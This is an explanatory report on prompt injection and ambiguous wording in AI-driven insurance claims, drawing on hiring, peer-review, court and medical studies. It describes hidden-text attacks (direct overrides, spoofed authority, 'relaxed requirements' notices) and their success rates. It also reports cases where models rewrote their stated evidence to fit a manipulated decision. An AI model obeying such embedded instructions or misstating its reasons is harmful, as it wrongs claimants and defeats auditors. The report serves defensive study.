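Most chat models use labels to distinguish a system message, which the operator writes, from a user message, and are trained to give the system message more weight. But the labels are tokens too, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that can fail. A model also cannot simply ignore every instruction outside the system message, because people often paste instructions and material into the same message. The model has to infer from wording and position which sentences to act on, and an attacker can write a sentence that looks as if the insurer wrote it.

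A claimant who types an instruction into an insurer's chatbot is attempting a direct injection. The line in the plumber's report is an indirect injection, because it sits in a document that someone else will give to the model. Indirect injection creates an extra problem for insurers, since the person who uploads a file may not know what it contains. A repairer hoping for a bigger job could add the line without telling the householder.

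### From the file to the recommendation

The hidden line can affect a payment only if text extraction picks it up. A PDF stores characters with their position, font, size and colour. A viewer uses all of this to draw the page, but many extraction tools copy the characters and discard the colour, so white text comes out as ordinary text.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested this step with white text and with text too small to notice. PyMuPDF (a common extraction library), the ChatGPT website, and the document reader Mistral OCR, when given the PDF file, picked up both kinds. The Gemini website and Mistral OCR, when given an image of the page, picked up neither. Bush and Gray write that white text remains visible to optical character recognition, the software that reads text from pictures, but Keuper's result suggests that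 this depends on whether the software actually reads the page as an image.

So the same plumber's report could be dangerous as an emailed PDF and harmless as a photograph of a printout. It is also hard to hide an instruction in the account that the householder types into the app, because a plain text box has no font colour. Any employee who read the claim would see the instruction, though in straight-through processing no employee reads the claim.

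Some invisible text gets into documents without any intent to deceive. A scanned invoice often has a layer of invisible characters that makes it searchable, and document templates leave stray white text behind. An insurer that treated every invisible character as fraud would accuse many honest builders.

After extraction, a language model summarises the report or fills in a record. The effect of hidden text at this stage depends on whether it is an instruction or data. Suppose the record has fields for a date, a cause and a cost. A hidden instruction to recommend payment has no field to go into, so it may be dropped, unless it changes how the model fills in the other fields. But a hidden sentence stating that the pipe burst suddenly on Tuesday goes into the "cause" field.

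The last model then recommends payment or refusal. If it receives only the finished record, it can't detect that the recorded cause came from text invisible to people. An employee reviewing the record would also miss the discrepancy unless they compared the record with the visible page.

An attack's chance of success is the product of its chances at each step. In an invented example, the extractor always passes on hidden text, the summary reflects it 40% of the time, and the recommendation then changes half the time, so the attack succeeds in 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of attempts. If the insurer switches to an extractor that reads page images, the first factor drops to nearly zero, and so does the attack's success rate. Most published experiments give a whole document to a single model that returns a verdict, so their success rates don't translate directly into rates of wrong payment in a system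 with several stages.

### How often people hide text in real resumes

The best evidence on how many people submit documents with hidden instructions or keywords comes from hiring. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real resumes held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches candidates to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several providers' application-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

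Their software first flagged text that a reader would be unlikely to see, such as type smaller than 4 points or close in colour to the background. GPT-5 then classified each flagged passage as a deliberate attempt at manipulation or a formatting accident. This process identified 2,030 resumes, which made up 1.19% of the first collection and 0.91% of the second.

Zhang and colleagues call their figure of about 1% a conservative lower bound, but it could be wrong in either direction. From a manual check of flagged resumes, they estimated that 86% of the flags were correct, which would reduce the count from 2,030 to about 1,750. They also checked 100 resumes that two detectors had not flagged and found no hidden text. But if the detectors had missed hidden text in 3% of such resumes, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in 20, so the true rate could be several times higher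 than 1%.

Data injection, which adds information without an explicit instruction, made up 90.5% of the hidden passages in the newer collection and 95.7% in the older one. The most common type was a list of skills. Some applicants had copied the job advert's requirements word for word, and others had added work experience or qualifications. The percentages for data injection imply that about 140 of the 196,682 resumes, or roughly one in 1,400, contained an instruction to the model.

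Most of those 140 or so job applicants combined several tricks, such as telling the model to disregard its task and then dictating the verdict. They wrote in ordinary sentences, and none used the near-gibberish strings that researchers generate by computer search to steer a particular model.

In the study's figures, the rate of hidden injections in resumes rose and then fell, although according to the abstract they have become noticeably more common over the past one to two years. In the older collection, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, reached about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the newer collection, it fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. The estimated number of affected resumes in the newer collection kept growing because the number of applications grew faster than the rate fell. Zhang and colleagues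 suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but they tested neither explanation.

It is also unclear how much of this is "prompt injection", since applicants were hiding skill lists in 2019, before employers commonly used language models to screen resumes. They were presumably trying to fool keyword searches, and many applicants may still be doing so. The study doesn't show whether the trick helped anyone, because its data didn't include which applicants were rejected.

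Applying the 1% rate from resumes to an insurer's claims would not give a sound estimate of how many contain injected text. Job seekers write their own resumes and can easily send the same doctored file to 50 employers, while a claim goes to one insurer and much of the file comes from plumbers, garages and clinics. Advice on beating resume software has also circulated for years. An applicant who gets caught usually loses one job opportunity, but a claimant could lose the payment and the policy, and face prosecution.

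These differences suggest a lower rate among householders, but householders could also gain more directly. A claim that fools the software may be paid within seconds, while a resume that does so only gets the applicant an interview. Claims with hidden instructions might also come mostly from a few senders. If one clinic had a hidden line in its report template, every claim it sent would include that line, so the rate could be 100% for that clinic and close to zero for most other providers.

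### Which hidden text changes a hiring model's answer

Researchers have measured the effect of hidden text in controlled tests, again mainly in hiring. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job adverts, paired candidates with jobs that suited them reasonably well, and drew 150 pairs at random. Language models rated each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack counted as successful if it raised the rating by at least one level.

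Mu and colleagues tried four kinds of hidden text: a statement to the model that the candidate was a strong match, repeated keywords from the job advert, invented work experience, and a claim that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. They put each kind in four places, including the end of the resume and fields such as the candidate's name or location. The table gives the average success rate over the four places for some of the models, with no defence in use.

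| Model | Instruction | Hidden keywords | Invented experience | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

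Hidden keywords were the weakest attack in 10 of the 12 set-ups that Mu and colleagues tested, but hidden skill lists are the most common trick in the real resumes that Zhang and colleagues searched. Job seekers seem to be using a method that suits older keyword software and has fairly little effect on most language models that read the whole resume. Zhang and colleagues argue that keywords may still be the more reliable choice where software first breaks a resume into fields and matches them against a list. Mu and colleagues didn't test such a system.

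Hidden text announcing relaxed requirements was the strongest attack in nine of the 12 set-ups. The equivalent in the kitchen claim would be a hidden notice in the plumber's report stating that the insurer has waived its exclusion for slow leaks. The notice would change the rule the model applies rather than the facts about the pipe, and a model that reads the policy and the report in one prompt would have to choose between two conflicting statements about the policy. The comparison with the other attacks isn't quite fair, though, because the text announcing relaxed requirements was long, repeated its message many times and included direct orders to give the top rating.

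The attacks succeeded less often when the models reasoned more, meaning that they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. Against GPT-5 mini, the attacks succeeded about 95% of the time on its lowest reasoning setting and about 21% of the time on its high setting. For Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model, switching reasoning on reduced the success rate only from about 46% to 35%. Reasoning takes time and costs money, so an insurer that advertises payment in seconds has a motive to choose the more vulnerable setting.

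Attack success rates for different models aren't strictly comparable, because an attack can't raise the rating of a candidate the model already rates as a strong match, the top rating. How often models gave that rating varied widely. In a separate comparison without attacks, a DeepSeek model gave it to 34% of candidates, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it to 1.3%. An attack on the DeepSeek model could have raised the ratings of only about two-thirds of those candidates.

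A raised rating could also be correct if the model's original rating was too harsh. Mu and colleagues therefore asked three people with hiring experience to rate some of the pairs, and identified 19 that all three considered unsuitable. Without an attack, the models rated 5.3% of these as potential or strong matches. With an attack, they rated 42.2% that way, averaged across all models and attacks. The sample is small, but rating these pairs as matches is clearly wrong, much like an unwarranted approval in insurance.

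### A more recent hiring audit

The commercial models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier. In *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They wrote artificial resumes for 14 jobs in fields such as software, law and medicine, and clearly instructed each model to shortlist only candidates who met every mandatory requirement.

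The instructions in the resumes took three forms. A direct override stated that a manager had already chosen the candidate, and told the model to mark every requirement as met. Authority spoofing claimed that the organisation had approved an exception. Evidence manipulation was subtler. Without mentioning the result, it described the review as a preliminary one in which related experience was enough, because someone would check the gaps later.

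All three have counterparts in insurance. A hidden line could state that an adjuster has already approved the claim, that head office has waived an exclusion, or that an estimate can replace a receipt at this stage. An employee would find the last one hardest to recognise as an attack, even if it were visible, because real claims files contain similar sentences.

Without protection, three of the four models often followed the embedded instructions. Roy and colleagues report that compliance fell from about 96% to below 6% when the prompt identified the resume as untrusted and separated it from the prompt's own instructions. Results differed greatly between models. GPT-OSS-120B followed none of the embedded instructions after a warning alone, while Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to follow them even when the prompt included a warning and every space in the resume was replaced with a marker character.

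Roy and colleagues also tested requests in which an employee without the authority asked the model to drop a requirement and shortlist someone. The models complied 65% of the time when the prompt contained no rules about who could change what, and about 6% of the time when it did. In an insurance company, a broker's contact or a junior adjuster could make a similar request without hiding anything.

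They then compared the models' decisions with the reasons given. The attack reversed the decision in 93 of 2,191 comparisons, which covered both insiders' requests and text in resumes. All 93 reversals came with a new fault in the justification, such as marking a requirement as met when the resume contained no evidence of it. Only eight of the 2,098 unchanged decisions had a new fault.

Someone auditing a claims system has a good chance of noticing a successful injection, at least of the kinds in this test, if they check the model's stated reasons against the visible document. Reading the reasons alone may not be enough, because in some cases the model changed its account of the evidence to fit the new decision. For example, when one candidate went from rejected to shortlisted, the model also changed the missing qualifications from "not met" to "met" and gave a matching explanation.

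The audit is a limited guide to insurance because it used artificial resumes, included no proprietary models, and kept the attack wordings fixed even after they failed. It does show that some models released long after prompt injection became widely known still needed help to distinguish resume content from instructions.

### Hidden text can also lower a score

Job applicants want higher ratings, so the hiring tests provide little evidence about unwarranted denials. Keuper tested attempts to both raise and lower scores in peer review, where researchers judge each other's papers before publication. Some researchers had hidden instructions in their papers to try to influence reviewers who relied on a language model to do the reviewing. Keuper took 1,000 papers submitted to a 2024 machine-learning conference and had ten models review each of them three times: once unaltered, once with a short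 request for high scores, and once with a short request for low ones.

The table gives the share of papers that seven of the models rated as borderline accept or better. It also gives the share of ratings that were invalid because the model used a number that wasn't on the conference's scale.

| Model | No injection | Request for high scores | Request for low scores | Invalid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
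| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% | 60% |

Human reviewers had given such ratings 43% of the time. Most of the models already scored papers so generously that a request for high scores could raise them only a little, so the request for low scores is the better test. That request cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate from 94% to zero.

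The last three models in the table barely reacted to either request. That doesn't make them a solution for insurers, because more than half of their ratings were invalid, most often a 4 on a scale that has no 4. They failed to follow the conference's instructions as well as the attacker's. Keuper speculates that the ability to follow instructions precisely makes a model easier to manipulate. The hiring results complicate this idea, since GPT-5 mini became much harder to manipulate when it reasoned more, and it presumably didn't get worse at following instructions.

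Keuper's set-up probably overstates the danger of a line buried in a long document. The injected sentence came before the paper in the user message, where a user's real request would normally appear. The separate test of PDF readers confirmed that white text near a paper's title can reach the model, but in the 1,000-paper experiment Keuper added the sentence after extracting the text.

Still, the negative result matters for liability claims, where the file contains documents from opposing parties. Suppose two drivers blame each other for a collision, and one submits a repair estimate with a hidden request to treat the other driver's account as unreliable. The second driver could receive an unwarranted denial despite submitting nothing unusual, and would have no way of knowing why.

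### Hidden text in court filings

Courts also read documents from opposing parties, and in 2026 several judges punished people for hiding instructions in them. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a man representing himself in a Connecticut court sued a medical company over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that he scattered instructions in white 3-point type through a July filing, telling any AI model reading the document to agree with it. According to the legal blog Alston Privacy, he also used the hidden text to ask for the reversal of a clerk's earlier refusal.

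Judge Walter Spader Jr. noted that the court doesn't use AI to process documents, so no model read the hidden text. White text is invisible on a printout, but it still leaves a gap. According to Bush and Gray, Spader was reviewing the filings on paper when he noticed an unusual amount of white space, and a closer look turned up the hidden text.

On August 6, 2026, the judge took away the plaintiff's right to file electronically, so he now has to bring his documents to the court on paper. The judge didn't dismiss the case. Bush and Gray believe this is the first decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a US court. The plaintiff told Koebler that the hidden text was an "audit" to find out whether the court was secretly using AI. Later filings contained more hidden messages, including a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants clip.

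The court's decision didn't depend on the attack having any effect. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the court's description of the text as invisible to a human reader but fully legible to software. Judge Spader objected to the secrecy, comparing the text to a private message to the court that the other side can't see or answer. This reasoning may be useful to insurers, because a hidden instruction to approve a claim isn't a false statement about the loss and so fits awkwardly into the traditional law of misrepresentation. A rule against secret messages to the decision-maker would cover both these instructions and hidden keywords that happen to be true.

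He also warned lawyers about documents they feed into their own AI tools, including witness statements and expert reports from the other side. Insurers receive both in disputed liability claims.

On May 12, 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, Brazil, fined two lawyers over a hidden command in a petition. Galileu, a generative AI system that Brazil's labour courts use to help draft rulings, exposed the command, Marques reports in *Prompt injection*. The command was for superficial scrutiny, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. The fine was 10% of the value of the claim, which Sagin gives as R$842,500.87 in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, so the lawyers owed about R$84,250, or $16,000. The court also referred them for discipline.

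A week earlier, an advisory body of the Minas Gerais courts in Brazil, CIJMG (2026), had recommended that judges punish hidden prompts strictly and report them to the bar association and public prosecutors. Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, reports that Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes has since fined a lawyer R$5,000 for commands hidden in a petition and aimed at the court's AI systems. The lawyer was defending a man accused over the attacks on government buildings in Brasília on January 8, 2023.

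These cases show that people will try this on an institution with power over them, even when their names are on the document and their careers are at stake. But they can't be used to estimate how often it works, because someone caught every one of these attempts. The judge in the Connecticut case noticed the hidden text because it left a gap on the page. Text hidden behind a letterhead or outside the edge of the page would have left no gap.

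## Can ambiguous or careless wording cause a wrong decision without any attacker?

Most claimants hide nothing and know little about how the insurer's software works, but wording can still produce a wrong decision for them. A policy term may have more than one reasonable meaning. An account of the loss may blur the fact that matters. A model may also react to something in the writing, such as nervousness or slang, that has no bearing on the claim. The kitchen claim could go wrong in any of these ways:

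| Source of error | Example | Who chose the words | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous policy term | The policy covers a "sudden" escape of water | The insurer | Read the term in the customer's favour |
| Ambiguous account of the loss | Water "had been coming through for a while" | The householder | Ask how long |
| Irrelevant style | "Well, I suppose the pipe sort of burst, maybe?" | The householder | Ignore the hedging and look at the pipe |

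Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish ambiguous words, which have several separate meanings, from vague ones, which have a single meaning with unclear boundaries. "Sudden" is both. It can mean "abrupt" or "unexpected", and even if everyone agrees on "abrupt", a leak that grew over forty minutes is a borderline case. The paper uses "ambiguity collapse" for a language model settling on one of a term's several legitimate meanings without the debate people would normally have about it. Gur-Arieh et al. accept that a model often has to pick a meaning to be useful. A claims classifier always has to, because none of its labels can indicate that the answer depends on what "sudden" means.

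### A trampoline and the word "landscaping"

James Snell, a landscaper in Fairhope, Alabama, installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's back garden. He dug the pit, built retaining walls of concrete block and topped them with a wooden cap. A few years later a girl fell off the trampoline and hit her face on the wood, and her father sued. Snell's liability insurer refused to defend him. His policy covered injuries arising from his listed operations, but it listed only "Insured performs landscaping" and didn't define "landscaping".

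In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, the trial judge held that the everyday meaning of "landscaping" didn't include installing a trampoline. The Eleventh Circuit also ruled for the insurer in 2024, but without deciding what the word meant. Snell's application had asked whether he built or erected recreational or playground equipment, and he had ticked "No". Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy, so he would have lost even if the court had found "landscaping" ambiguous and read it in his favour.

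One of the appeal judges, Kevin Newsom, wrote separately about the hours he had spent on the word "landscaping" before the court found this other basis for its decision. Some dictionary definitions required an aesthetic purpose, but Newsom had once regraded his own yard for practical reasons and considered that landscaping. Photographs of Snell's pit didn't look like landscaping to him, though he couldn't say why. He then asked ChatGPT, which answered that installing an in-ground trampoline can be part of landscaping. Google's Bard gave a less definite answer. Newsom suggested that judges might consider such answers alongside dictionaries.

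A trial judge and a chatbot therefore disagreed about an ordinary word, although nobody had tampered with anything. Insurance law has a rule for such cases, *contra proferentem* ("against the one who puts it forward"). According to IRMI's *contra proferentem rule*, an insurance reference entry, a court first asks whether the policy language is ambiguous. If it is, the court looks at outside evidence of what the two sides intended. If that doesn't settle the meaning, the court adopts the reading that favours the customer. Claims Journal's *Historical Tour of the Contra Proferentem Doctrine* (2014) reports that a Minnesota appeals court justified the rule on the grounds that the insurer usually has more bargaining power and offers the contract on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

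*A Theory of Insurance Policy Interpretation*, a law review article, calls the rule that ambiguous policy wording is read against the insurer the first principle of insurance law, but also observes that policy language is in a sense always ambiguous. So a lot depends on how much doubt a court requires before it applies the rule.

A model that chooses the most likely meaning doesn't follow this rule. Suppose it gives a 60% probability to "sudden" meaning "abrupt", which would exclude the kitchen claim, and 40% to "unexpected", which would cover it. The model would refuse the claim. A court would order the insurer to pay if it found both readings reasonable and no outside evidence to decide between them. The insurer could instruct its model to apply the rule, but the model would then have to recognise that a term is ambiguous, which is harder than choosing a meaning.

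The rule also applies only to the policy's wording. When the doubt is about what happened, the outcome can depend on who has to prove it. The Eleventh Circuit explained that in Alabama the customer must prove that a loss falls within the coverage, while the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies. If the kitchen policy covers only a "sudden" escape of water, doubt about "for a while" hurts the householder. If it covers all escapes of water but excludes slow leaks, the same doubt hurts the insurer. A classifier that simply reports 55% for "slow leak" in both cases doesn't account for who has to prove what.

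### Asking a model what a policy means

In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), Purushothama, Min and colleagues tested whether language models give stable answers to questions like the one in Snell's case. They took 138 scenarios from an earlier study of human readers, which had based them on real insurance contracts. Each scenario defines a type of cover and describes a loss that may or may not fall within it. In one, a policy covers "car accessories" and a minor accident damages a GPS unit in the car.

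In the earlier study, 1,338 native English speakers in the United States judged whether the policy covered the loss, with about 30 answers for each scenario. The majority said that it did in 84 scenarios and that it did not in 54.

Purushothama and colleagues gave the scenarios to 15 models and asked about each one in nine ways, without changing the policy or the facts. They asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no" and then "no or yes", and whether the customer was *not* covered. They also asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement that the policy covered the loss, or that it didn't, and offered the two answers as options A and B in both orders.

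In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both answers at least once across nine forms of the question. This figure partly reflects wording that also confuses people, such as "do you disagree that John is not covered?" Four of the nine forms produced about two-thirds of the answers that went against a model's own majority. Even without those four forms, the answers were unanimous only a third of the time. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, was much steadier, giving the same answer to at least seven of the nine forms in 125 of its 138 scenarios.

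Some of the smaller models' answers barely depended on the scenario. Asked the plain "yes or no" question, one version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, refused cover in all 138 scenarios, and two others granted it in all 138. A larger Llama model tended to agree with whatever statement it received. Its share of answers in favour of cover shifted by 46 percentage points when the statement changed from "John is covered" to "John is not covered".

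This experiment kept the claimant's words the same and changed only the question, which the insurer writes in a claims system. An engineer who asks "is this loss excluded?" instead of "is this loss covered?" could change a large number of decisions without meaning to. Purushothama and colleagues warn about "prompt shopping", in which someone with a stake in the answer rewords the question until the model gives the answer they want. An insurer could do this deliberately, or get the same result by accident if it never tests a second wording.

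The models' agreement with the human readers was moderate at best. GPT-4 matched the majority in 83% of scenarios, while a model that always answered "covered" would have matched it in 61%. The 83% figure probably overstates the agreement, because the researchers used the human answers to choose the cut-off that turned GPT-4's probabilities into decisions. People could also answer "can't decide", an option the models didn't have. The majority of lay readers isn't always right about the law, although many American judges give great weight to the ordinary meaning of words.

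One of GPT-4's worst errors resembles the kitchen claim. Belinda, a sculptor, has a policy that covers damage from a sudden flow of water "from an internal source, such as a burst pipe". She fills a bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered this, presumably because paint isn't water. GPT-4's answer was strongly in favour of cover. This may be partly because the question directed the model to the phrase "internal source", which a bathtub arguably is, and not to the word "water".

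The models in this study are now old; they include GPT-2, from 2019, and the newest date from 2024. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) summarises later work from Schneider's group, which also took part in the original study. That work found that state-of-the-art models are less sensitive than smaller ones to how a question is framed, and that their answers correlate to some extent with people's. They can still give an implausible answer when they have to choose between yes and no. The instability in *Prompting from the bench* is therefore a poor guide to the best current models, though stable answers can still be wrong. It is a fair warning to an insurer that runs a small model to save money.

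### Wrong decisions when the facts are clear

Errors are common even when the wording is clear. In *InsClaimBench*, the October 2026 benchmark, six models made the right payout decision 74% to 80% of the time. Four claims experts, who reviewed about a tenth of the case families without seeing the reference answers, got about 97% right. On these figures, the models' error rate was between six and eight times the experts'.

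The benchmark has 3,780 cases in car, property and health insurance. Each decision depends on a set of small rules, such as whether the customer disclosed a fact truthfully, and the model must judge each rule true or false. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, judged 95.5% of individual rules correctly but got every rule right in only 36.9% of cases. The other five models got every rule right in between 15% and 32% of cases.

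That drop is roughly what independent mistakes would produce. The average case has about 23 rules, so a model that gets each one right with probability 0.955 would get all 23 right with probability 0.955^23, or about 35%.

The experts reportedly got every rule right in 92% of the cases they reviewed, although their accuracy on individual rules, 94%, was slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both figures can be correct only if the experts' mistakes were concentrated in a few cases where they got most of the rules wrong. That would be odd, so it is safer to compare the payout decisions.

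Rules contribute to three larger judgements: whether the contract and the claimant are eligible, what happened and what caused it, and whether the policy covers it. All six models did worst on what happened and why, getting 70% to 76% correct. The kitchen claim depends on that judgement. In property claims, GPT-5.6 Sol was also wrong 44% of the time on a rule about whether an expense fell under a contractual exclusion.

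#### Pairs of cases that differ in one fact

*InsClaimBench* includes 3,405 counterfactual pairs. To make each pair, a language model takes a complete claim file and rewrites the facts behind one rule so that the correct answer to that rule reverses, leaving unrelated facts unchanged. In a kitchen claim, for example, the plumber might find a fresh split in the pipe in one version and years of limescale in the other. Formulas written by experts determine which later judgements should change and which should not.

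When one of the three larger judgements should have changed between the original case and the new version, models that had got it right in the original got it wrong in the new version 29% to 40% of the time. They made the opposite mistake less often, changing a larger judgement that should have stayed the same in 6% to 16% of comparisons. Even when a model had judged every changed rule correctly and calculated the original payment correctly, it got the new payment wrong in 9% to 19% of pairs.

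These pairs also show how a correct decision can hide a wrong reason. A claim usually has to pass several tests, so failing any one of them justifies a refusal. Suppose the pipe burst a week after the householder's policy lapsed. A model that wrongly decides the pipe had been leaking for months will recommend refusing the claim, which is correct only because the policy had lapsed. An insurer that checks only outcomes will record a success. If the model then makes the same mistake about a householder with a valid policy, that householder will be wrongly denied.

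In the benchmark, models often made the right payout decision but got at least one rule wrong. This happened in 48% to 67% of all cases, depending on the model, while 2% to 5% had every rule right and the wrong decision. The researchers also picked out pairs in which the correct payment was the same in both versions, a larger judgement should have changed, and the model got both payments right. Between 27% and 68% of these pairs contained a mistake in a judgement that should have changed, although each model had fewer than 150 such pairs.

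A wrong answer about a rule wasn't necessarily the reason for the model's decision, because the researchers asked about the rules, the larger judgements and the payout in separate requests and didn't show the model its earlier answers. A system that made the model work through the rules first and then base the payout on them might do better or worse.

#### How far the benchmark can be trusted

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the case files and was also one of the six models tested, which could have given it an advantage. To check, the researchers had a DeepSeek model write a second set of cases. Payout accuracy changed by no more than about 1.1 percentage points in any of 24 comparisons, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Any such advantage therefore seems to have had little effect on the payout results.

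The use of synthetic files matters more. The generator wrote each scenario to make particular rules clearly true or clearly false, whereas real claims files have gaps and contradictions. The error rates therefore mostly exclude the effect of ambiguous wording, and real files could well be harder for both experts and models. But developers have released stronger models since the test, and several of the six tested were small or low-cost versions. The published results fairly represent what an insurer might have been running in mid-2026, but not the best models it could buy now.

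Measuring an attack on a claims model requires a baseline like this one. If the model already gets one decision in five wrong, counting all its wrong decisions after an attack will make the attack look more effective than it was. The researcher has to compare each decision with the model's decision on the unaltered claim.

### Nervous patients and colourful patients

The best evidence on how irrelevant writing style affects decisions comes from medicine. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) and its September 2026 successor measure the effect of style on triage and treatment advice. Neither tests claims, prior authorization or any other insurance decision.

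MedPerturb contains 800 clinical texts, many of them versions of the same cases. A language model rewrote patients' messages to swap or remove the patient's gender, to make the wording sound unsure ("kind of", "maybe"), or to make it more colourful ("wow", "really"). Four models and 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians, then answered three yes-or-no questions about each text: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource.

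The models' recommendations changed more than the readers' did when gender or style changed. But when the readers saw a model's summary of a simulated conversation with the patient instead of the original case description, they recommended fewer tests and more care at home. The models' advice didn't shift in this way. The effect of format may matter to insurers as much as the effects of gender and style, because a model's summary of a claim could influence an employee who relies on it to review the claim, even when every sentence in the summary is true.

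*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, collected 7,356 judgements from ten physicians and compared them with more than 226,000 responses from five models. The correct answer for each case was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original version. By that measure, GPT-4o was right on 91.7% of the original cases and the physicians on 90.5%.

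GPT-4o was the most accurate model on the original, neatly written cases, but its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the patient's tone became colourful. A test using only the original cases would not have revealed this weakness. Qwen2.5-32B lost almost 16 points with the same change, and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 under every kind of change, including changes of gender. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy on the original cases but never lost more than 3.6 points.

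A rewritten message might describe a slightly different patient, since someone who is "really, really" in pain may need to be seen sooner. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same after the rewrite. Averaged over the changes in gender and tone, scores fell by 1.3 points for MedGemma-27B, about 3.5 each for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, 13 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The physicians' score rose by 0.8 points, but the comparison favored them because the cases were selected for the stability of their own recommendations. This filter also doesn't rule out medically relevant rewrites, since a patient's condition can change without changing a yes-or-no answer.

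All five models predate 2026. Newer ones may be steadier, but research on courts gives some reason for caution. In *Judge AI* (November 2026), a study of language models deciding appeals, newer models almost always upheld a judgment when precedent required it, however sympathetic the defendant was. They were less consistent when precedent required them to overturn it. *Judge AI* suggests that models lean towards upholding judgments because most real appeals end that way. A claims model trained on an insurer's past decisions could similarly lean towards the most common outcome, and irrelevant details might affect its decisions most when a claim calls for a different one.

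Applying the medical results to insurance is also difficult because hedging is sometimes relevant to a claim. "I think it was Tuesday" is weaker evidence of the date than "it was Tuesday", and an adjuster may reasonably ask for the plumber's invoice to confirm it. But a householder who says that the pipe "sort of burst" is probably just speaking casually. A model would have to distinguish hedging that expresses real doubt from hedging that is only a habit of speech, and a fair test would have to include both.

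### Who bears the errors

When a policy term is ambiguous, the law in principle makes the insurer bear the cost, but the customer bears it until somebody challenges the refusal to pay. Many people won't appeal over a few hundred dollars, so an insurer whose software always picks the most likely meaning could keep money that a court would have awarded to its customers, without anyone deciding to do so.

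The research doesn't establish whether wrong decisions more often favor the claimant or the insurer. *InsClaimBench* reports how many payout decisions were wrong, but doesn't separate payments the insurer didn't owe from refusals of claims it should have paid.

In life insurance, *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) found that models leaned towards denial. Each model judged 58 scenarios against ten contracts, answering "covered", "denied" or "not applicable". The most common error was answering "denied" when the correct answer was "not applicable". In some of these cases, the contract had neither extra cover for accidental death nor an exclusion for drugs or alcohol, so the standard death benefit was still payable. If claims software treated "denied" as a decision to refuse the whole claim, a bereaved family would lose a benefit that the insurer owed.

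*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) put 25 questions about legal reasonableness to models and to people. The models' answers broadly tracked people's but favoured governments and corporations more. The same lean in claims decisions would hurt claimants, though the questions weren't about claims. In the medical studies, models leaned the other way and recommended care that physicians thought unnecessary. An insurer would have to test its own system to know which way it errs.

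The same chatbot study found that models' answers varied less than people's, so a customer who gets an unfavorable reading of "landscaping" from one model is less likely to get a better one from another.

Errors caused by writing style won't affect all customers equally. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues chose the uncertain and colourful styles in their study partly because earlier research had linked such language to under-represented groups of patients and to poorer care. In insurance, people who write in a second language, are upset, or have never read a policy are probably the most exposed.

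### Can an honest claimant tell?

The householder usually can't tell that wording caused a denial, because a claimant sees only one account and one outcome, not what would have happened to the same claim in different words. A letter stating that the policy excludes slow leaks would show how the insurer had classified the loss, but not that three words in the first notice had led to that classification.

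Even a detailed letter may not give the reason that decides the case. Snell's insurer told him that the injury hadn't arisen from landscaping. He complained that the letter didn't explain how the insurer defined "landscaping", but the Eleventh Circuit said that proving bad faith under Alabama law takes far more than a poor explanation. He lost because of a box on his application form. The letter hadn't specifically relied on it, but the policy allowed the insurer to raise further reasons later.

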